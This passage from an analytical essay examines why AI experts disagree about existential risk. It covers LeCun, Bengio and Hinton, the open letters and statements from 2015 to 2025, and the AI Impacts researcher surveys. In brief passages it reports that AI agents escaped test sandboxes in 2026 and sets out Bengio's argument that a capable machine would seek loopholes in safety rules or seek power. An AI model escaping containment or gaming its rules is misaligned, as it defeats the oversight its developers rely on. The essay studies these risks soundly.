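His first argument is that current language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers them a dead end and left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. These models are meant to learn how their surroundings behave and predict what will happen next, as people do. At a press event in Seoul on 12 October, he said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated (Park, 2026, *Yann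 LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"*).

LeCun's exception for mathematics and programming is a large one, because they are much of what AI researchers do. Bengio argued in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, in July 2024, that a machine could be dangerous without matching people at everything. If it matched the best AI researchers, its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break, and they might find whatever was still missing. LeCun may still be right that the missing ideas are hard, but he accepts that machines will eventually be smarter than people, and his company is trying to supply what he says today's systems lack. His criticism of language models is therefore a reason to expect the danger later, and he needs a further argument to show that it won't come at all.

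That argument is about objectives. In the 2024 interviews that Bojić analysed, LeCun repeated his view that engineers can leave out any drive to dominate. In Seoul he added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Bengio replies that deep learning engineers design how a system learns rather than designing its behaviour directly, and that what it learns is too complex for them to rule out unwanted goals. He also doubts that they could write adequate rules. If a machine can't easily reach its goal within a safety rule written in ordinary language, he argues, it will search for a reading of the rule that permits what it needs to do, much as corporate lawyers search for loopholes. Governments close loopholes after companies have used them, but Bengio doubts that they would get many chances to do so against a machine smarter than any lawyer.

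LeCun expects plenty of tries at making AI safe, because he thinks AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no machine will suddenly acquire superhuman powers. He said in Seoul that with proper safety standards, AI development is safer than building jets. In 2019 he had remarked that early jetliners lost wings. Engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes, so the comparison is reassuring only if AI's early failures are small enough to learn from. Gradual progress would make that more likely, but Bengio thinks automated research could compress the last stage of progress into months.

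In 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from sandboxes, the sealed-off environments engineers use for testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blamed these failures on leaky sandboxes. A better sandbox would presumably have held the agents, and building one is ordinary engineering. However, LeCun's explanation doesn't address why the agents went through the leak, which is what worries people like Bengio.

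LeCun has also argued that the people who are terrified of human-level AI are rarely the ones who build AI models. Hinton, Bengio and Amodei are counterexamples, but Aidan Gomez, another builder, sides with LeCun. Gomez co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and was running an AI company in which Hinton had invested. He told O'Brien that the fears were "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. Since there are famous builders on both sides, naming them cannot settle what most builders think.

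LeCun's interests are mixed. Meta sold AI products while he worked there, and his claim that language models are a dead end is now also a sales pitch for AMI Labs. But he left a senior job at one of the world's richest companies to act on that belief, which suggests he holds it sincerely.

### Compared with Russell

If critics dismissed Russell's warnings mainly because he worked in the wrong branch of AI, they should have taken the same warnings seriously from Hinton and Bengio. But Russell spoke out in 2013 and 2014, when the best systems could barely caption a photograph, and Hinton and Bengio spoke out just after a chatbot had surprised the field. Any difference in how researchers received the warnings could be due to the speakers or the chatbot.

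Russell also had less to lose by speaking out. He had never claimed that AI was safe, and his warnings drew attention to his own research programme. Bengio had to admit that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" and that the work on which he had built his identity might be dangerous. Lazarus reports that Hinton had been unable to sleep for months, and Hinton told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. Such losses make their warnings more convincing, as they would for any expert. Hinton's career suffered little, though, since he was near retirement and kept his reputation.

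Hinton had said 2070 and Bengio had said decades to centuries, and both decided within a few months that they had been badly wrong. A surprise that large shows that an expert's old forecast was poor, but not that the new one is good, since the same person made both with much the same methods. It best supports a wider range of dates than either man had allowed before.

### Later honours and posts

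In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks he had done decades earlier. The prize had nothing to do with his forecasts, so it gave people who already knew of his Turing Award no new reason to believe them. But Merton's research on fame suggests that many people found him more credible afterwards. The Nobel Prize is also familiar to people who have never heard of the Turing Award. *ASI existential risk*, an essay on why informed people disagree so strongly about superintelligence, introduces him with both prizes before quoting his suggestion that it might be sensible to stop developing these systems altogether.

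Bengio gained a different kind of authority by chairing what is now called the International AI Safety Report. Governments that met at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023 commissioned this review of the research. According to Bengio, the project involved 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and more than 70 experts by July 2024. The report is meant to describe the state of the science, including disagreements, and Bengio says it shows a range of views on loss of control.

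A review like this can make AI risk concerns credible without endorsing them. An official who would never read an advocate's essay may well read a document that 30 governments helped produce, and will find that it treats loss of control as a question for scientists. Fifteen years earlier, AAAI's panel had considered the same question and proposed reassuring the public. The governments also picked Bengio after he had begun warning of extinction, so his warnings evidently had not disqualified him.

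Bengio argues for his personal views in the July 2024 essay and repeatedly refers readers to the report he chairs. He does this openly, and the report surveys the literature he needs. But a casual reader could easily conclude that 70 experts share his opinion, when many of them may have agreed only that the report describes the dispute fairly.

### Who followed them

It is hard to find a named researcher who clearly credits Hinton or Bengio with changing their mind. The best candidate is Bengio himself, who praises a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023 for explaining why digital machines would surpass people once they learned as well as people do. But Bengio had signed a public letter urging caution in March, so the talk can only have strengthened a view he was already forming. On 3 May he told O'Brien that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, but that he was the more optimistic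 of the two and worried that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help.

Less famous researchers may also have influenced more famous ones. A commenter on *Yoshua Bengio how rogue AIs may arise*, a LessWrong post, gives much of the credit for Bengio's concern to Krueger, who as a doctoral student had many conversations with Bengio about alignment. This is one commenter's opinion, but Bengio thanks Krueger in his 2023 essays. If the commenter is right, Krueger's arguments may have prepared Bengio to interpret ChatGPT as he did.

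Hinton and Bengio have failed to persuade several of the people closest to them. Bengio has debated many times with LeCun, whom he calls a friend, and LeCun has not changed his mind. Hinton invested in Gomez's company, but Gomez was not persuaded either. Other critics accept that the subject is serious but object to the emphasis. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes the journalist Alex Reisner's complaint that Bengio, in a talk about harms that might be years away, passed over today's fake videos and chatbot-related mental health problems. Bengio has replied to such complaints that nobody asks campaigners to stop talking about climate change in case it distracts from child labour.

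In July 2024 Bengio wrote that people no longer systematically ridiculed extreme risks, though they still did not take them seriously enough. In the same essay he argued from authority, writing that the "three most cited experts" in AI, presumably including himself, were now worried.

### When equals disagree

How much the Turing Award winners' two-to-one split should sway an outsider depends on whether Hinton and Bengio changed their minds independently. If all three are as discerning as the expert in the earlier invented example, two independent endorsements and one denial would raise a listener's belief from 5% to about 14%, but if Bengio merely followed Hinton, it would stay at 5%. The truth is probably in between, because Bengio changed his mind before he heard Hinton's talk, but both men were reacting to the same chatbots.

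It is more useful to find out what they disagree about. Bojić counted 28 passages about existential and long-term risk in two interviews with Hinton and only five in two with LeCun, but found that all three men acknowledged economic disruption and the manipulation of opinion. Bengio suggests splitting the question into four probabilities:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
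- *B*: given *A*, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: given *A*, someone will make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: if *A* happens and then *B* or *C*, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then roughly

$$P_A \times [1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)] \times (1-P_D)$$

The middle term is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens, assuming they are independent. The answers below are invented and did not come from any of the three men.

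| | Worried expert | Unworried expert |
|---|---|---|
| *A*: superhuman AI within ten years | 50% | 10% |
| *B*: deliberate misuse | 90% | 90% |
| *C*: dangerous misalignment | 80% | 30% |
| *D*: defences hold | 90% | 99% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 4.9% | 0.09% |

If the second expert adopted the first one's answer on misalignment, the risk would still be about 0.1%, because both already expect somebody to misuse the machine. Adopting the first expert's answer on defences would raise it tenfold. Arguing about whether engineers can choose safe objectives, as Russell and LeCun did, would therefore hardly address the source of these two experts' disagreement. *ASI existential risk* similarly argues that people are wrong to dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue machine implausible, since dangerous technologies that AI helps to create could be catastrophic without one.

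Bengio thinks the disagreement is itself a reason for caution. In a May 2023 interview quoted by AI Impacts, he said that if experts disagree, "it means we don't know", and that if people don't know whether something is dangerous, they must protect themselves. He later illustrated this with two physicists who disagreed in 1939 about what it meant to be conservative. Enrico Fermi wanted to play down the 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction, while Leo Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio thinks scientists should avoid claims they can't support, as Fermi did, but decision-makers should act like Szilard.

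The strength of the argument depends on the numbers. Suppose a precaution costs one hundredth as much as the catastrophe would and halves the risk. It is then worth taking if the risk is above 2%. Averaging the two experts in the table, as Bengio recommends, gives 2.5%, which favours the precaution. An average of two estimates is always at least half the higher one, however confident the other expert is that the risk is low. Statisticians sometimes use the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives 0.7%, too low to justify the precaution. Experts disagree about many alleged dangers, so always deferring to the most worried expert would be very expensive.

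Bengio answers that AI is not a case of tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous losses, and he cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. LeCun disputes the value of precaution. When advocates of caution called for a delay in research in 2023, he said that a delay would only reduce the knowledge people could use to make the technology safer. If he is right, a delay would do more harm than it appears to and might not lower the risk at all.

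## Open letters and joint statements from 2015 to 2025

LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about AI risk, but all three signed an open letter in January 2015 on making AI safe and useful. Norvig and Bostrom also signed it, as did Russell and Etzioni, who argued about surveys the following year. People who disagree this much can sign the same text only if it leaves out most of what they disagree about. Three later statements included more of the disputed points, and LeCun did not sign them.

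### The 2015 letter

The letter followed a private conference in Puerto Rico that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded FLI in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of both organisations, paid for the conference, according to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*.

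The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". It said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which is the alignment problem in its mildest form. It did not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, and the closest it came was a reference to avoiding "potential pitfalls". An attached document suggested research topics in economics, law, computer security and other fields.

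The letter's drafters also invited readers to see safety as part of AI. They described the AAAI panel of 2008–09 as an early example of safety work, which they called "a significant expansion of the field of AI itself". This is the expanding kind of boundary-work. Both of the panel's chairs signed the letter, and they did not need to retract anything to do so, because the drafters asked for little more than the research that some of the panellists had already wanted.

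AAAI's *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), when it had nearly 7,000 signatures. The editor listed the earliest signatories in the order they signed, starting with Russell, who is identified as co-author of the standard textbook.

Stop Killer Robots reported that on 15 January, four days after the letter came out, Elon Musk gave $10 million for FLI-administered research grants to carry out the letter's recommendations. In *The AI Wars*, FLI's review of the year, Conn (2015) also lists $15 million for a new research centre and the launch of OpenAI with $1 billion. Musk himself linked his gift to the letter, but Conn offers no evidence that the letter led to the research centre's funding or OpenAI's launch.

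Conn also describes a symposium that December at Neural Information Processing Systems, a major machine learning conference. LeCun said he did not know what "human-level intelligence" meant. Ng was glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI but didn't want to spend his own time on it. Conn concluded that the speakers disagreed more about when to start safety work than about whether to do it. Her conclusion may be a little generous to her employer's cause, though it fits Krueger's memory of polite indifference in the same period. Researchers could approve of safety work without being worried about AI, so a signature on the 2015 letter is evidence only of approval.

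### The demand for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's next letter on the subject, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, was much more specific. Dated 22 March 2023, it called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. The letter urged governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance.

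Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. Signatories also had to accept GPT-4 as the threshold and six months as a useful length for the pause.

The letter's reasons for the pause go well beyond extinction. It asks whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, and whether they should automate all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. The footnotes cite both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper that Timnit Gebru co-wrote on the harms of large language models.

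According to The Decoder, the signatories included Bengio, Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the language-model critic Gary Marcus, and three researchers at Google's DeepMind. LeCun openly opposed a delay, but FLI did not publish a list of people who declined, so readers cannot tell how many people it asked or what share of them signed.

The number of people who signed the letter is uncertain. In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute's page had 31,810 signatures, but two students who studied the letter in the spring of 2023 put the total at over 50,000. The institute's *AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016) describes how its staff confirm email addresses, filter out duplicates and review names before publishing them, so the larger figure may include signatures that had not yet been checked.

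No major AI company paused. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* adds that Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

### Why experts signed it

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 people for *Why They're Worried* (2023). These were the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and nearly all the early signatories from their university. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads on five continents.

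Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

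The signatories wanted the letter to get attention. Several hoped to reach regulators, and others the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since none of them wanted to slow down alone. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone with a chance of building the first general AI would let a group of academics get in the way. Baeza-Yates said he expected the letter to have an impact because of its main signatories, which is a small piece of direct evidence that famous names attract others.

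Their worries included false information, fraud, job losses and the power of a few large companies. James Koppel, who had trained as a computer scientist, was one of the few who worried most about extinction, and argued that even a 1% chance was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people should deal with the danger already present. Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the reinforcement learning textbook, was somewhere in between. He repeated his book's warning that a machine may meet its objective in unexpected ways.

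This course paper was not peer-reviewed, and about three-quarters of the people the students contacted did not contribute. The students also chose early signatories, hundreds of whom FLI had approached personally, and people who found the letter online later may have signed for other reasons. But people gain little by admitting that they signed a letter they disagreed with, so the admissions are believable. They suggest that a signature on the pause letter is poor evidence that the signatory expected a catastrophe. A signature is better evidence of credibility in the sense used here, because even Vardi thought the letter deserved to be heard.

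### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a much shorter text, a single sentence, on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn That Minimizing ‘Risk of Extinction From AI’* reported that the statement on extinction risk had more than 300 signatories on the day of its release. They included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Eric Horvitz, who had set up AAAI's reassuring panel fifteen years earlier, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. It also lists signatories who wrote standard textbooks, including both authors of the one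 on AI, two authors of the one on deep learning, and one author of the one on reinforcement learning. The centre evidently expected textbooks to impress people, although Goodfellow and Bengio's deep learning textbook has no chapter on risk.

The three texts show how hard it is for a statement to be specific and still attract a broad range of signatories. In 2015 LeCun could sign because the letter did not mention the danger he disputed. In March 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI could not have signed in good faith without stopping his company's main work. In May he could endorse a frightening claim and carry on as before because the sentence proposed no remedy.

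Drafters cut claims because each additional one can reduce the share of readers who accept the whole text. Suppose a text makes four claims, and each sympathetic reader has an 80% chance of accepting any one of them. If the chances are independent, about 41% of those readers accept all four, whereas 80% would accept a text with a single claim. Some people, like Vardi, will sign without accepting everything, but their signatures don't show which claims they accept.

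The single sentence leaves some ambiguity. A signatory might fear a machine that escapes control, or a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could sign alongside someone who puts it at one in two.

### How a joint statement works

According to the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, people can find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and the signatures were meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does. The announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, describes the same hope in terms of the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme.

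Suppose that 30 of the 100 researchers in a department are worried about AI risk, but each will say so only after ten colleagues have. Nobody speaks, so each of the 30 may conclude that hardly anyone agrees with them. If an organiser then asks all the researchers privately and publishes the 30 names together, each name appears alongside 29 others and nobody has to go first. A colleague who begins to worry the next year will find it easy to say so.

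The Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected hundreds of signatures in the weeks before it published the pause letter. The signers have to be people researchers respect, because an actor's signature gives little protection to a computer scientist who fears looking foolish in front of colleagues.

A statement can do all this without persuading anyone. The 30 researchers in the example believed the same thing before and after the statement, but became more willing to say it. If more researchers expressed concern in the summer of 2023, some may have been worried for years. Interviews with people who spoke up only after the statement could help show whether they had changed their minds or had just become more willing to speak.

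A signed letter can also mislead readers about what its signatories believe. Someone who read the pause letter could easily have supposed that a thousand experts feared for the survival of civilisation, but Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that many of them did not. The one-sentence statement about extinction is less open to this misreading because it contains no other claim that someone might sign it to support.

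### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics raised this objection within days of the pause letter. In the title of a reply dated 29 March 2023, which Struckman and Kupiec cite, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called the letter misleading and accused it of ignoring "the real risks". In May, Aidan Gomez told O'Brien that talk of models launching nuclear weapons harmed practical policy work. After the extinction statement, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

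*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply by a former academic director of the Cambridge centre that co-organised the 2015 conference, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. The pause letter had also called for several measures that would help with present harms, including legal liability, labels for synthetic content and new regulators, though some readers may remember only its most frightening lines.

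*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which participants saw different accounts of the risks of AI. The sample was over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research programme of the Zurich universities. Accounts of existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes, but no less concerned about harms such as bias and false information.

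*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, reports that Emma Hoes had publicly called the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom". The finding is more convincing because she had little reason to want a result that would help the people who warn about them.

The experiments weaken the distraction objection as a claim about public opinion but don't settle it as a claim about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislature has time for only so many hearings, so one on superintelligence may displace one on facial recognition, even if every member worries about both. The same paper cites research by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

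### Do the warnings serve the companies?

The heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, which inevitably raised the suspicion that the warning served their commercial interests. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether it was a marketing ploy. Warning that a product might end the world makes the product sound powerful and the company sound responsible.

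*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, divides the suspicion that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two steps. The talk must increase hype and investment, and the hype must then draw attention away from those harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation of the first step, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry. It also finds that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. But it grants that executives who resist regulation while praising self-regulation could distract from those harms.

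The dates are also evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear. Wiener had no product to sell, and Russell addressed the Beijing conference two years before OpenAI existed. But the history is awkward for the advocates too, because their warnings, even if they were never advertising, may have helped to justify starting some of the companies that now worry them. In 2015 Conn counted OpenAI's launch as good news for safety research, and less than eight years later FLI was asking laboratories like OpenAI to stop.

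Readers can allow for the executives' possible commercial motives by ignoring their signatures. Signing committed the executives to nothing, so their signatures are weak evidence of either sincerity or a ploy. A critic who thinks the statement was marketing needs another explanation for why Barto, Hinton and Bengio signed it. Barto was retired, Hinton had just left Google, and Bengio had never worked for a large technology company.

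### A small circle of funders

Another objection concerns the movement that produced the letters. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues trace how a community formed around AI safety, existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. They describe how the community develops and spreads its ideas through career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A summary of Ahmed's talk at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, adds that members now work across industry, academia and policy organisations, and that this guarantees them a continuing part in the global debate.

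Tallinn co-founded the two organisations behind the 2015 conference, paid for the conference and signed the open letter. Musk, an adviser to one of the organisations, also signed it and gave $10 million, which the other organisation distributed as grants. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and ten colleagues from their two institutes were among the early signatories.

None of this makes the claims false. Every research field needs money and recruits people who find its questions important. But it does make the experts' endorsements less independent. If the same donors and forums helped shape many of the experts who endorse a claim, a listener should give their agreement less weight than their number suggests. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the AI safety community may also have lost some of the strengths of academic life by developing its ideas separately.

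One reply is that the funding has changed. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of grants and publications, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 in what had been "a one-donor field". The new funders included Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union. This reply works better for future statements than for past ones, since the 2015 letter and both 2023 texts came from the earlier period. Officials may also have taken advice from the same community when deciding what to fund.

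The better reply is that the objection applies much more strongly to a young researcher whose fellowship came from the community than to Hinton, Barto or Martin Hellman, a pioneer of cryptography who signed in May 2023. All three made their careers decades before anyone offered grants for AI safety.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 FLI published a statement whose signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", a much stronger demand than a pause. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that people can develop superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a republished version of FLI's launch announcement, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most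 cognitive tasks.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at launch, including Prince Harry and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon. Five Nobel laureates, an adviser to the Pope and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice also signed. Tegmark told a reporter that he had written to the heads of all the major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign.

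In the table below, the counts at release come from CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), Fortune, Complex and AFP. The later counts come from the Future of Life Institute.

| Text | Signatures at or near release | Later count | Leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic among the signatories named at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015, research priorities | Over 70 | 11,251 by September 2026 | DeepMind's three founders |
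| March 2023, six-month pause | Over 1,100 | 31,810 by August 2026 | None |
| May 2023, extinction risk | Over 300 | Not given | The heads of all three |
| October 2025, prohibition | Over 700 | 134,015 by September 2026 | None |

The 2025 statement made the strongest demand and attracted the most signatures, so a specific demand does not necessarily make a statement less popular. But anyone could sign it online, so the total probably reflects publicity more than expert opinion. Specific demands do change who signs, and company leaders signed the two texts that would have required nothing of their companies.

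Russell argued that the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is a fair reading of the two conditions, but the organisers called it a "prohibition". They also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark said that 95% did not want a race to build it. He seems to have subtracted the 5% who supported unregulated development from 100%, but some of the others may have wanted both regulation and speed, or had no opinion.

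Warning of extinction may not be the best way to win such support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that extinction warnings have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. FLI's next coalition moved in that direction. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* describes a March 2026 declaration that trade unions and religious groups joined. Its 34 principles cover corporate power and the labelling of AI content as well as human control. The article also reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse FLI of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and let China get ahead.

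In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced American legislation. Miotti, who runs a campaign for such laws, treats the 2025 statement as part of the momentum behind them, but he attributes lawmakers' sudden interest mainly to an Anthropic employee's resignation that month.

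The 2025 statement also gives researchers' opinions a role they did not have in the earlier texts, because the prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety. Bengio and a few colleagues could keep the ban in place for decades if consensus means near-unanimity, but the ban might end sooner than its supporters would like if a majority is enough. The signatories did not specify which scientists would count or how to measure their agreement.

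## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

The AI Impacts surveys are the obvious place to look for the scientific consensus that the 2025 statement requires. Katja Grace has led all four rounds. In their most quoted result, the median researcher gives a 5% chance to an outcome about as bad as human extinction. Bengio has cited a similar figure, so such surveys are now used as arguments in the dispute as well as evidence about it.

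Unlike a list of signatures, the surveys also let readers compare researchers' answers from before and after Hinton and Bengio spoke out, because almost all the questions have stayed the same since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

### How the surveys work

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 round, the largest of the four, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five AI conferences or in one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) answered. The 2016 and 2022 rounds had covered only two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML.

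Grace and colleagues tested whether payment would get more researchers to reply by offering one pilot group $50 each and another group nothing. They extended the offer to everyone because the paid group replied at a substantially higher rate. Their invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people with strong views on extinction would have no special reason to accept or refuse.

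No respondent saw every question. To keep the survey short for each person, the software showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. Because the selection was random, the people who answered any one question should resemble the whole sample. Grace and colleagues could also word the same question differently for different people and see whether the answers changed.

For forecasts of dates, each respondent supplied three points. Half of them gave the number of years until they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other half gave the chance of it within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each person's points:

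$$F_i(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k_i)\,\theta_i^{k_i}}\int_0^t x^{k_i-1}e^{-x/\theta_i}\,dx$$

Here *F<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the probability that person *i* assigns to HLMI existing within *t* years. The number *k<sub>i</sub>* sets the curve's shape, and *θ<sub>i</sub>* stretches it over a longer or shorter period. The published forecast is the average of these curves, and its headline date is the year the average reaches 50%.

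The headline date is when the average of the respondents' probabilities of HLMI reaches 50%, which can differ from the average of their own dates. Suppose one researcher gives a 50% chance of HLMI within 10 years and another gives a 50% chance within 100, and both forecasts follow the simplest gamma curve, with *k* = 1. Their chances of HLMI within *t* years are then 1 − 2<sup>−*t*/10</sup> and 1 − 2<sup>−*t*/100</sup>. After 26 years the first researcher's chance is about 84% and the second's about 16%, which average 50%. The combined forecast is therefore 26 years, which is closer to the first researcher's 10 years than to the 55-year average of the two dates.

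An answer of "never" counts as 100 million years. If a quarter of respondents gave no realistic chance at any date, as a quarter of Etzioni's fellows did, the others' curves would have to average 67% for the combined curve to reach 50%. Other analysts might reasonably combine the answers differently. In December 2024 AI Impacts published a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. *reanalyzing the 2023 expert survey on progress in ai*, a post on LessWrong, points readers to open code for running their own analyses.

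### Eight years of answers

| Round | Responses | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | At least 232 | Somewhat higher than later | 2061 | 5% | Not asked | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 5% | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% | 5% | 70% |
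| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | Not given | 10% | 72% |

The figures for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts. The 2024 figures come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 2016 sample size is the number of people who answered one question, so the full sample was at least that large. Portfolio puts the 2022 forecast at 2059, as AI Impacts originally did before small changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060.

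The two columns on risk come from different questions. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to assign probabilities totaling 100% to possible outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the table shows the answers to the most general one.

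Many of the researchers surveyed in 2023 were optimistic on balance but still saw some chance of disaster. About 68% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Nearly half of the optimists gave it at least that chance, and these optimists made up more than half of everyone who did. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful for humanity, about 35% of respondents said slower, 38% said faster, and 27% said the current pace.

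### Russell's argument as a survey question

Grace and colleagues also gave some respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument about flawed objectives, then asked how important and how hard the problem was, and how valuable it was to work on. In 2023, 41% called it very important and another 13% said it was among the most important problems in the field. 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. However, respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

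This is roughly the position Andrew Ng took when he compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars. A researcher might hold it because the dangerous machines seem far off, because the problem looks too hard to make progress on yet, or because enough people are already working on it. The answers don't show which reason was most common.

Other answers in the same round suggest where researchers agree and disagree with Russell. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which is close to his claim that a capable machine will sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. They were less convinced that machines would seek control. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that AI systems might have by 2043, and the median respondent gave less than an even chance to only one of them, "take actions to attain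 power".

Sceptics can quote another result from the same round. Asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research, 44% of respondents said to a large extent and 11% said almost entirely. The question didn't specify whose concerns or which risks, and Grace and colleagues suspect that respondents had the general public in mind. A researcher can therefore take Russell's problem seriously and still believe that most people's worries come from misunderstanding. If the respondents to each question represent the whole sample, at least 9% of researchers must hold both views, since 54% think Russell's problem very important and 55% blame people's concerns largely or almost entirely on misunderstanding.

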